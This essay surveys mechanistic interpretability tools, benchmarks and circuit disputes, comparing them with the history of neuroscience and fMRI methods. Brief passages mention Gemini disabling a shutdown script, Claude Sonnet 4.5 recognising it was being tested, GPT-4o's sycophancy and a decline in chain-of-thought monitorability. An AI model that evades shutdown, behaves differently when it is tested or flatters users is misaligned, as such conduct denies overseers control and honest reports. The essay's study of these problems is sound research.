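Suppose a linear probe finds a direction for some concept, an SAE has a feature close to it, and adding the direction changes the model's behaviour. All three methods assume that concepts are directions, so their agreement is less independent than the agreement between instruments that Hacking describes.

That assumption can fail. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and a property is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and there is no steering vector. Logistic regression does no better than guessing. An SAE might learn one feature for each of the four points, but none for the property. All three methods would miss the property, and their agreement would not be evidence that the model lacks it. A small neural network trained as a probe could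 find it easily.

Agreement between two tools is weaker evidence the more their causes of error overlap. If each tool misleads in 10% of cases and their errors are unrelated, both mislead in 1% of cases. If a shared assumption causes 8 of those 10 percentage points, both mislead in about 8% of cases, so the second tool adds little as a check on the first.

The three methods do differ in other ways, so I would count them as partly independent, roughly like two microscopes with the same lens. An SAE doesn't depend on labels as a probe does, so when an SAE feature matches a probe's direction, the probe is less likely to have merely learned a labelling mistake. Steering is an intervention, like the needle in the cell, but an imprecise one because a vector for one concept usually carries parts of others.

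Better checks use a different kind of evidence. Researchers can edit the prompt, replace a whole activation instead of one direction, or search the training data. For instance, researchers traced Claude's unexpected reply in Russian to particular training examples, which exist regardless of how the model represents features.

### Models with known circuits

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering into three steps: splitting a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. If a test fails, either of the first two steps could be at fault. Using a model whose workings are already known removes much of that ambiguity. Researchers can check their methods against it, much as microscopists check a microscope against a grid of known spacing.

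Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. For the text "x a x b", the marks are 1, 0, 1, 0 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Researchers know which components perform this computation, so they can run a circuit-finding method on the model and count the connections the method misses or wrongly includes.

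This makes it possible to test whether an explanation matches the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness, and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the outputs to match. For an ordinary language model, nobody has a list of the true steps to compare with.

Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, however. By default, Tracr gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, so there is no superposition for an SAE to undo. InterpBench, from Rohan Gupta, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues in 2024, makes the reference models more realistic by training them. The researchers assign each step of a known program to a component of the network. They run the program on two inputs, copy one intermediate value from the second run into the first, and record the new output. Then they make the corresponding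 swap in the network and train it to give the same output. They also swap the activations of components that have no assigned step, and train the network so that those swaps leave its output unchanged. The resulting network is a product of gradient descent, but its circuit is known, at least as far as the training succeeded.

Weber's critics had to ask whether the known signal resembled the unknown one, and these models still leave that question open. A method that fails on a ten-line program is probably not worth trying on Claude. Success is weaker evidence that the method will work on Claude, because a large model may spread one computation over hundreds of components and several overlapping mechanisms. Small networks that learned an algorithm by themselves are a useful middle case. Sharkey and colleagues mention one that learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using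 Fourier transforms, a method researchers worked out only afterwards.

### Shared benchmarks

Reference models are of limited use if every group scores its methods differently. Two benchmarks from 2025 tried to supply common procedures.

SAEBench, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues, measures SAEs in eight ways, including how well a few features can classify text and how often a specific feature absorbs a general one. The researchers trained and released more than 200 SAEs with eight designs, so others could compare new designs with old ones under the same conditions. SAEs that scored better on the usual measures, reconstruction and sparsity, did not reliably do better on the practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs, in which smaller dictionaries nest inside larger ones and each has to reconstruct the activation by itself, did slightly worse on the usual measures but kept concepts separate much better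 than the other designs.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, has two parts. The first tests how well methods find the components responsible for a behaviour, using ordinary language models and a model from InterpBench. The best were attribution methods, such as relatives of attribution patching, and methods that learn which connections can be removed. The second part tests how well methods locate a particular variable in a model's activations, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A supervised method that learns which directions to swap did best, and SAE features were no better than plain neurons. The SAE result agrees with the probing comparisons, and because it came from intervening on the model, it is a little more independent of them than another probing study would be.

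Neither benchmark has become a common scale for the field. AuditBench, CHIVE and Pando, all from 2026, each use their own test models and scores, so their results can't be compared directly. Barez and colleagues still count evaluation and benchmarking among the open problems, and they propose their own framework with five dimensions. Steering research has come closest to a common scale, since several groups have reported AxBench scores for new methods. But those scores come from one particular language model's ratings, so the scale depends on that model much as the Royal Society's scale depended on a single object in 1663. If the developer withdraws the model, later scores may not be comparable with earlier ones.

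Some of this variety is probably reasonable. Thermometry dealt with a single quantity, whereas interpretability researchers want to monitor models, find hidden goals and explain computations. There is no obvious reason why one score should cover all of these.

### Which boxes can stay closed?

In *Science in Action*, Latour (1987) describes a programmer in Paris in 1985 who displays the DNA double helix on an Eclipse computer. Neither gives him any trouble. Five years earlier, engineers in Massachusetts had been struggling to make a prototype of that machine run at all, and in 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick did not know how many strands DNA had. Latour calls both the computer and the helix black boxes, a term he applies to facts as well as machines, because only their inputs and outputs matter to the programmer. He also stresses that a black box becomes harder to reopen once people build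 on it, as the programmer did when he wrote the double helix into thousands of lines of code.

The software that reads and changes activations is the clearest example of a closed box in interpretability. Few users of TransformerLens read its source code, and they don't usually need to, because anyone who doubts it can run the original model and compare the numbers. The operation of activation patching is nearly as safe to trust, although its results still need interpretation.

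Researchers can use linear probes without re-examining them under the conditions where someone has tested them against labels. Outside those conditions the probes need checking again, as Google DeepMind's researchers found when they tried a simple averaging probe on long prompts. Mercury thermometers had a similar problem, agreeing well enough up to about 100°C but giving increasingly different readings above it. A monitoring probe should therefore come with a statement of the prompt lengths, languages and attacks it was tested on, and few users would think to ask for one.

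In steering, researchers can rely on adding a vector to a model's activations, but not on the vector's label. They cannot yet use SAE features, attribution graphs or NLA descriptions without checking them case by case, and most of the published successes involved such checks.

Watson nearly went wrong by relying on a claim that chemists had treated as settled too early. While trying to work out how the bases of DNA pair up, he copied their chemical forms from textbooks and found that each base fitted neatly with another of its own kind. Jerry Donohue, an American crystallographer who happened to share his office, told him that the textbooks were wrong and that chemists had chosen those forms on very little evidence. Watson wrote that without Donohue he might have gone on trying to pair like with like.

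Researchers could come to rely on automatically generated labels for SAE features without checking them. The labels are easy to load and look like facts, and AxBench has already used them as its list of concepts. Most have been checked only by asking a language model to predict where the feature is active. Before building on a label, a researcher should at least look at the feature's activity on texts from several sources and test whether increasing its activation has the effect the label implies.

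## Does neuroscience show that research tools accumulate?

Neuroscience resembles interpretability more closely than thermometry does, because neuroscientists also want to know how a large network of units produces behaviour. They have been building tools for much longer than interpretability researchers. Some of those tools have built on each other for decades, but understanding of how the brain computes has advanced more slowly than the tools.

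### Recording from neurons

A neuron keeps a voltage across its membrane. It signals by letting ions (charged atoms) flow through channels in the membrane, which causes a brief pulse of voltage called a spike. Spikes are hard to study because current changes the voltage, and the new voltage opens or closes more channels. The voltage clamp, which Kenneth Cole developed in the 1940s, prevents this feedback by holding the voltage at a chosen value. An electronic circuit injects whatever current cancels the flow through the membrane, so the injected current measures that flow.

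Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used the clamp on the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre thick enough to hold a wire. They described the current as

$$I = C\frac{dV}{dt} + g_{Na}(V - E_{Na}) + g_K(V - E_K) + g_L(V - E_L),$$

where $C$ is the membrane's capacity to store charge, the $g$ terms are its conductances for sodium, potassium and a small leak, and each $E$ is the voltage at which that flow stops. When the clamp holds $V$ constant, the first term is zero. Hodgkin and Huxley then replaced sodium in the surrounding fluid with another substance to separate the sodium current from the potassium current. In 1952 they calculated from these measurements that a spike should travel at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2.

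In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann pressed a fine glass pipette against a frog muscle fibre and recorded the current through single channels. Their method, the patch clamp, applies the voltage clamp's feedback circuit to a tiny patch of membrane. Later versions could also record from a whole small cell, so researchers could study ordinary mammalian neurons, which are much smaller than the squid's giant axon. This is inheritance in the strict sense, and the new method let researchers ask many more questions.

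Calcium imaging, by contrast, detects spikes indirectly. Calcium enters a neuron when it spikes, so researchers add a dye or protein that glows when it binds calcium and watch hundreds of cells through a microscope. A cell's brightness doesn't directly show how many spikes it fired, so to find out, researchers patch a cell and record its spikes and its glow together. The makers of GCaMP6, a widely used family of indicator proteins from 2013, used such recordings to show that it could detect single spikes. In 2021 Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison under the conditions of a typical experiment, with many cells in view and less light from each, and found that the indicators often missed more than 90% of single spikes.

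Neuropixels probes came from another line of tools, metal electrodes placed near cells. Each probe is a thin silicon shank that records 384 channels at once, often in several brain regions. Because the probe sits outside the cells, software has to work out which spikes came from the same neuron, a step called spike sorting. Researchers have tested spike sorting by patching a neuron next to the probe.

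None of these newer methods replaced the patch clamp, because none is better at measuring a single cell's voltage and currents. Calcium imaging shows where each cell is, which Neuropixels probes can't do, but it is slower. Neither measures the small voltage changes below the threshold for a spike.

### Perturbing neurons

The oldest way to find out what a brain region does is to study what happens when it is damaged. In 1861 Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had been able to say little except "tan" and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Such lesions suggest that a region is necessary for a function, but they are usually large and permanent, and other regions may take over the function. Electrical stimulation, which Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig used in 1870 to make a dog's muscles twitch, is brief and repeatable, but the current excites many kinds of cells near the electrode,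 as well as fibres that are only passing through.

Stimulation became much more informative when researchers combined it with recording. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome recorded from a visual area in monkeys that were judging which way dots moved. When they found a group of neurons that responded most to one direction, they passed a weak current through the same electrode. The monkeys then chose that direction more often. This showed that the neurons' activity could influence the decision, whereas recording had shown only that it matched the motion.

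Optogenetics made stimulation more selective. Researchers give chosen types of neuron the gene for a light-sensitive channel from a green alga, so that light makes those neurons fire. Researchers used the voltage clamp to characterise the channel in frog eggs, and in 2005 Edward Boyden and colleagues used the patch clamp to show that flashes of light could trigger single spikes in neurons.

About ten years later, several groups put the light-sensitive channel and a calcium indicator into the same cells. In a 2019 experiment, James Marshel and colleagues trained mice to report the orientation of a striped pattern and found the neurons that responded to each orientation. When they activated those neurons with light, the mice behaved as if they had seen the pattern. The experiment needed both tools, so it is a clear case of combination even without a three-armed comparison. But when the tools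 are combined, the light used for imaging can also weakly activate the cells.

Older tools remain the reference for newer ones throughout this history.

| Newer tool | Older tool used to check it | What the check shows |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium indicators | Patch clamp | How many spikes produce a given change in brightness |
| Spike sorting for dense probes | Patch clamp | Whether the software assigns spikes to the right cell |
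| Light-sensitive channels | Voltage clamp and patch clamp | How much current flows and whether the cell fires |
| Functional MRI | Electrodes | Which neural activity the blood signal follows |

### False positives in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly follow neural activity, in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Researchers usually run a separate statistical test on each voxel. A human brain fills about 60,000 voxels in a typical scan, so even if there is no real effect in any voxel, a threshold of $p < 0.001$ gives about 60 false positives.

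In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, first presented as a poster in 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person felt. At $p < 0.001$, a cluster of voxels in its brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column appeared to respond to the photographs. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. They also checked 490 fMRI studies from 2008 in five journals. Only about 71% had used such a correction, although the major software packages already included them.

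But using a correction didn't guarantee the right error rate. Testing voxels separately with a strict correction misses many real effects, so most researchers test clusters. They keep the voxels that pass a first threshold, then check whether any group of neighbours is larger than expected by chance. Standard software calculated this by assuming that scans are equally smooth throughout the brain and that the correlation between voxels falls off quickly with distance. In real scans, distant voxels are more correlated than that, so large clusters appear by chance more often than the software predicted.

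In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) tested the software on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They pretended that these people had been doing a task, drew random groups and ran about three million analyses, counting any significant result as a false positive. The error rate should have been 5%. It was at or below that for single voxels, but for clusters it reached 70% in the worst cases. In *fMRI clusterf*, Gelman (2016) quotes the paper's original summary, in which the researchers questioned the validity of some 40,000 studies.

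That number was too high, and within weeks the researchers replaced it with "a number of fMRI studies" in *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016). Flandin and Friston defended the standard method in *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* (2017), arguing that it fails only when the first threshold is too lax, which experts already knew. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols estimated that about 2,500 of 23,000 published studies had used the most problematic setting, a first threshold of $p = 0.01$. But they also found error rates above 5% at the stricter threshold of 0.001, so Flandin and Friston's defence was only partly right.

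The main alternative is a permutation test, which makes fewer assumptions. To compare two groups of 20 people, a researcher reshuffles people between the groups thousands of times, notes the largest cluster each time and checks how often it exceeds the real one. The test gave the correct error rate for comparisons between two groups. When Eklund and colleagues tested a single group, they sometimes still got too many false positives, partly because of signals from a large vein. For scans from one city, Oulu, they had to retrain a noise filter on local data to get the correct error rate.

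All three major packages now offer permutation tests, but many researchers kept using lax thresholds. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* found that 53% of studies using clusters had a first threshold looser than 0.001 or didn't report one, down from about 61% in an earlier survey. One package, FSL, defaulted to 0.01, and only 23% of the studies that used it chose 0.001 or stricter.

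Shared software had therefore spread a mistake through the literature. Public scans helped Eklund and colleagues expose it, and other groups could rerun their scripts. But few laboratories had archived the data behind their published studies, so although researchers could correct the method, they will mostly never know which old results would hold up if reanalyzed.

### One protocol in ten laboratories

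Two laboratories may get different recordings even when the analysis is sound. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, tested this with Neuropixels probes. Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, report 121 recording sessions from ten laboratories that used the same equipment, surgery, training and data processing. The mice turned a wheel to report where a pattern appeared, and every experimenter aimed the probe at the same place in the brain.

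On average, the probes entered the brain 0.36 mm from the planned point, and some missed the deeper target regions altogether. Experimenters had moved them to avoid blood vessels, but only by about 0.10 mm on average. The researchers suspect that landmarks on the skull don't line up reliably with the brain underneath.

They discarded 39 of the recordings because of incomplete data, poor quality or too few trials by the mouse. In the remaining 82, basic measurements such as firing rates were mostly consistent. A classifier given five such measurements could identify the brain region they came from but not the laboratory.

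Results about what neurons do were less consistent. In one part of the thalamus, one laboratory found no average change in firing when the mice moved, while another found a large one. Laboratories also differed in the proportion of neurons in a visual area that responded to the pattern. When Banga and colleagues instead described each neuron by how it responded to many variables together, they again couldn't tell which laboratory the data came from. Individual sparse autoencoder (SAE) features likewise seem less stable than the subspaces they occupy.

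The study can't show how much the shared protocol helped, because no laboratory recorded without it. Banga and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what to expect from the literature, where laboratories use different protocols. The common data processing also let them reanalyze two older datasets, where they found a similar number of neurons per recording site to their own. Few of the affected fMRI studies can be reanalyzed this way.

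### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes* (2011) that better tools might shift the bottleneck from obtaining data to interpreting it. He and Eric Jonas tried an extreme case in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), applying common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The circuits that add numbers are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

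Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all the connections among its 3,510 main transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it and record everything it did. They had it start up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each as a behaviour.

| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
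| Removing one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They carry out simple general operations, such as parts of addition |
| Relating activity to the picture | Transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
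| Predicting one region's activity from another's | Some real influences, such as registers on the accumulator (which holds results) | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read-write signal | How the chip processes information |

The lesion result is the easiest to misread. If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong among the games tested, the transistor isn't necessarily specific to Donkey Kong, because an untested game might need it too. An interpretability researcher who deletes a feature and finds that one behaviour stops could likewise wrongly conclude that the feature serves only that behaviour.

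Jonas and Kording conclude that these methods wouldn't be enough to understand the brain, even with unlimited data. They don't dismiss the methods entirely, since the simulation couldn't have been built without the wiring diagram. But the diagram and the recordings didn't lead to the account that electrical engineering students learn.

The experiment is less damning than it first appears. Brains differ from chips in many ways, although Jonas and Kording argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. They also used the methods fairly naively. They only started the games and never played them, so the chip didn't do much of what it can do. They acknowledge that running simpler code, such as one repeated calculation, would have made the lesions more informative, and that someone who knew about adders could have looked for them.

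Jonas and Kording also intervened only by lesioning transistors. They never chose transistors by their activity and then set them to particular values, as Marshel and colleagues did with neurons. Doing so might have exposed many of the misleading matches with pixel brightness. The study shows that tools can produce more and more data without a matching gain in understanding, but it didn't try the strongest experiments available in neuroscience.

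Neuroscience also has a good counterexample. In Hodgkin and Huxley's work, a better instrument led within a few years to equations that still describe how spikes arise. They had a narrow question and a quantity they could isolate. Nobody has a comparable account of how a mouse decides which way to turn the wheel.

### How well does the comparison fit interpretability?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for an "MRI for AI" that can reliably diagnose problems in advanced models, and compares changing a model's features to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". Given what happened with fMRI, the second comparison is probably more useful. The two fields are most alike in pairing recording with perturbation. Interpretability researchers read a direction with a probe and then steer along it, or use an attribution graph to predict what will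 happen when they suppress a feature. The pairing matters as much in models as in monkey experiments, since Arad and colleagues found that SAE features that respond to a concept often don't steer the model towards it.

The biggest difference between neuroscience and interpretability is access. Most of neuroscience's recording tools lasted because they could record something earlier ones couldn't, such as single channels or hundreds of cells at once. Anyone with a model's weights can already read and change every activation, so the clearest accumulation in neuroscience solved a problem that interpretability mostly doesn't have. Interpretability researchers lack a way to make sense of complete data, and neuroscience's methods failed to provide one when applied to the microprocessor.

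Exact repetition should help interpretability researchers avoid some of the failures in neuroscience. They can select a layer exactly, whereas neuroscientists can miss their target by a third of a millimetre. They can also rerun an old analysis as long as someone has kept the model, and test a tool where it should find nothing, as Eklund and colleagues did with resting scans and Adebayo and colleagues did with randomized networks. But they still run huge numbers of tests. Someone who checks a million SAE features for a link with deception at $p < 0.001$ should expect about 1,000 false matches, and should confirm any promising feature on new data.

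The last difference is that the brain stays much the same, while developers replace their models every few months. Hodgkin and Huxley's equations still apply to squid axons, and a mouse recording from 2015 still describes the same kind of brain. A dictionary trained on last year's model may be of little use on this year's, and may be expensive to replace.

However, neuroscientists have changed subjects too, from squid to frogs to mice. The voltage clamp kept working because neurons in all these animals signal with voltages across a membrane, whereas an atlas of the mouse brain doesn't help with squid. By the same reasoning, activation patching should carry over to new models more easily than any dictionary, because it only requires activations that researchers can save and replace. The logit lens requires more, because earlier layers must represent information in roughly the same way as the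 last one. Future developers may choose designs in which that isn't true, a problem neuroscientists don't have because animals' neurons will keep using ion channels.

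## Is rapid turnover of methods healthy or a sign of missing foundations?

Neuroscientists still use the patch clamp fifty years after its invention, while some interpretability methods have lost favour within two or three years. Sceptics take this turnover as evidence that the field has few methods that work. It could also mean that researchers are trying many ideas and dropping the ones that fail.

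### The argument from the record

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that an explanation short enough for a person to use must leave out nearly everything in a modern model, whose weights take up terabytes. They expect such an explanation to miss the rare cases, where safety problems often arise. They also list five past disappointments: feature visualization, saliency maps, the BERT study of top examples, a circuit analysis of the language model Chinchilla, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

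In 2023, DeepMind researchers found a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the work took months, and the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. This is a good reason to doubt that such work scales, although the explanation was incomplete rather than false. The BERT study differs because it exposed a misleading practice, and its own result still stands. Hendrycks and Hiscott also chose the five cases because the results were disappointing. Their list leaves out linear probes, activation patching and induction heads, so we can't use it to estimate how often methods fail.

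SAEs are on the list partly because a simple baseline beat them at detecting harmful requests. One such loss shows only that another method does that job better. It becomes evidence that the method failed if the method was meant for that job and the result recurs elsewhere. The later comparisons on 113 tasks largely meet that standard for classifying labelled concepts, despite the exception at Rakuten, but finding unlabelled features is a separate job.

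Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on. They say it has helped make models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. But in AxBench, the one representation engineering method tested steered worse than SAE features, and prompting beat both. If losing to a baseline on one benchmark were enough reason to reject SAEs, it would be enough to reject representation engineering too.

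Representation engineering does not seem to derive from any of the five cases. Its closest relatives are linear probes and steering vectors, which the list omits. Sharkey and colleagues classify Zou and colleagues' work on representations as mechanistic interpretability, alongside probes and sparse dictionaries. The record therefore looks worse than it would if Hendrycks and Hiscott had counted the relatives of their preferred method. The two approaches can also overlap. In an unreviewed comment on the article, a reader reported that 13 of 15 SAE features in a small fine-tuned Llama model had almost no effect individually, but some groups had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. The comment describes patterns across many neurons that someone found with an SAE.

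### Potts's replies

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025), an interpretability researcher at Stanford, answers sceptics in general without naming Hendrycks and Hiscott. He argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than organisms because people designed them and they are closed, deterministic systems, and he points out that biologists haven't given up on understanding organisms.

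He also gives examples of analysis that improved models:

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find an image classifier that was then the best on a leading benchmark.
- The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers.
- Researchers studied how transformers represent word order and replaced the original scheme with ones that work on much longer texts.

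The first example is awkward for Hendrycks and Hiscott, because saliency maps are attribution methods too. But Potts doesn't show how much each improvement owed to interpretability, and he counts the work on word order only as interpretability "in a broad sense". Successes under a broader definition are weaker evidence about the disputed tools. His examples are also mostly about using knowledge of networks to build better networks, which could happen even if interpretability tools didn't build on one another.

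Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safe. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and system prompt. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working. Later that year, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the success he wanted, because the model had begun to recognise the tests.

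### Why methods fall out of use

A method can lose users because someone refutes it, as Adebayo and colleagues largely did with guided backpropagation, or because a better tool replaces it. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers once commonly split activations into parts with principal component analysis and similar methods, but that sparse dictionaries have overtaken these for language models. Suppose a network with two-dimensional activations stores three features, in directions 120 degrees apart. Principal component analysis returns at most two perpendicular directions, so it can't find all three features, but an SAE, which learns a sparse dictionary, can. This advantage depends on the superposition hypothesis being right.

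Sometimes a method becomes less useful because the models change. Researchers often read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, as Nanda's team did when Gemini disabled a shutdown script. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability, roughly how well a reader of this text can tell what the model is doing, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Nobody had refuted the method or found a better one. Researchers still use it, and a later model might be easier to monitor, but they now learn less from it about one of the models they most want to understand.

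Fashion is the hardest cause to document, because few people give it as their reason. The best example is probably the rush into SAEs. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, have a strong bias towards exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, and that six months after an influential SAE paper, it had learned little about whether SAEs could do what it hoped. Hendrycks and Hiscott suspect that mechanistic work attracts people with a taste for neat explanations. But Nanda's team had evidence when it later made SAE research a lower priority, so fashion better explains why so many people started working on SAEs than why some stopped.

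### When it pays to try methods that usually fail

Suppose a field has ten years and a reliable method that yields 5 findings a year, or 50 in total. Researchers can instead spend the first year testing a new method and find nothing that year. The new method has a 20% chance of yielding 10 findings a year from then on. If it fails, they return to the old one. The expected total is

$$0.2 \times 9 \times 10 + 0.8 \times 9 \times 5 = 18 + 36 = 54.$$

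The test is worth running even though it fails four times in five. If researchers can test a different method after each failure, their best plan is to test up to four, which raises the expected total to about 58. All four fail with probability $0.8^4$, or about 41%. An observer would then see four promising methods fail in a row, even though the researchers had chosen well.

With only four years left, researchers can expect 18 findings if they run one test, compared with 20 if they stay with the old method, so they should stop exploring. People who expect dangerous AI soon therefore have a reason to prefer methods that already work.

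This example assumes that a year is enough to find out whether the new method works. If researchers could not tell and used it for the remaining nine years, they would expect 18 findings instead of 54. A field can be healthy even if its new methods often fail, as long as researchers have tests that can detect the failures.

### No definition of a feature, and more than one circuit

Sharkey and colleagues say that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, even though SAEs are meant to find features. Some researchers call an SAE's dictionary entries "latents" because "feature" has several meanings. When researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4 modelled language only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Without a definition of a feature, it is hard to say whether the SAE missed some features or whether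 part of what GPT-4 computes doesn't consist of features.

Sharkey and colleagues still think the field can make progress, because even a confused concept can be useful. The history of thermometers supports this view, since scientists improved them while disagreeing about what heat was.

A harder problem is that several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Theirs had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every subnetwork. To test an algorithm, they used activation patching on the neurons that supposedly held an intermediate value, and checked whether the output changed as it would under that algorithm.

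Two different algorithms passed perfectly, each in several sets of neurons. Many subnetworks also computed XOR without error on their own, and the researchers could interpret each one in several ways.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one circuit must have several interpretations, because an interpretation depends on how much detail it includes. But Méloux and colleagues fixed both the level of detail and the behaviour, and still found conflicting explanations. They suggest that researchers could accept this if each explanation lets them predict or control the network. Anyone who wants to know what the network is really doing would need stricter tests.

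Large models may have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. For example, if four components add 5, 4, 3 and 2 units to the score for the right answer, and the model gives that answer whenever the total exceeds 6, then the first and last components are enough, and so are the middle two. Each pair adds up to 7, and the pairs share no components. Such coincidences become more common as the number of components grows.

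Results also depend on the choice of test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that setting neurons to zero gave completely different results from replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of five models, found that the result depended on the size of the parts. Circuits made of whole components, such as MLPs, varied little between examples of a task but also looked much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

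*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites some evidence on the other side from work on Gemma 2B. The circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects was very similar in English and Spanish, because both used the same direction to represent whether the subject was singular or plural. Some structure may therefore recur even when the list of components doesn't, as seems to happen with SAEs trained from different random seeds.

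### Two accounts of the same small network

The best-documented disagreement of this kind concerns networks that combine permutations. A permutation is a rearrangement, and five objects have 120 of them. The network receives two permutations and must output the one that has the same effect as applying them in sequence.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network turns each permutation into a matrix $\rho$ and multiplies the matrices. It then scores each possible answer $c$ for inputs $a$ and $b$ by

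$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A clock with four hours shows how this works. Each hour is a rotation by 90 degrees, so adding 1 and 2 gives a rotation of 270 degrees. The last matrix turns the hand back by $c$ hours, and the trace is twice the cosine of the angle that remains. For $c = 3$ no angle remains and the score is 2. The other answers score 0 or −2.

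Chughtai and colleagues found that this formula's scores for just two kinds of matrix explained 84.8% of the variation in the output of a network trained on permutations. Deleting the rest did not make the network worse.

Stander, Yu and colleagues recreated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. Except in one simple case, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. Instead, the neurons sorted permutations into classes called cosets, such as all those that send object 1 to place 5. If a neuron receives 2 from the first permutation and −2 from the second, for example, the total of zero means that the combined permutation belongs to the neuron's class. Any other total rules it out. Checking all 25 pairs of object and place is enough to identify the combined permutation.

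ReLU sets negative totals to zero as well, so the network needs extra neurons to tell the two cases apart. If this account is right, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help. Stander and colleagues tried it on 128 networks, and the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. They also argued that their account fitted most of the first team's evidence equally well.

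Both papers passed peer review. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found that each team had described real properties of single neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices reorder a small fixed set of vectors, which produces both the matrix patterns and the classes. This account also explains why networks learn one kind of four-dimensional matrix more often than another. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the more common kind and at least 100 for the other.

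Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should give a high guarantee quickly. On 100 networks, trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average. Programs based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks, but nothing for the rest. Those based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. This result doesn't refute the coset account, because an explanation can be turned into such a program in more than one way, and Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks.

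They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and got similar results. This is worrying because interventions are usually the strongest evidence in interpretability, and here they seemed to support an explanation that was wrong for that network.

The dispute can support the view that foundations are missing, because two careful teams disagreed even though they could test every input and mathematicians already understood the task completely. Researchers have neither advantage with a language model. The dispute can also support the view that turnover is healthy. Nanda, who had worked on the first paper, told the second team to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. The third paper appeared only 20 months after the first and used findings from both teams. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) has since reused the task, network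 and training setup of Stander and colleagues.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for continuous review. They want a public platform where researchers can attach replications, negative results and criticisms to a paper at any time and receive credit for them. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn readers when one fails. Over time, the community would turn what it learned into guidelines for checking new work.

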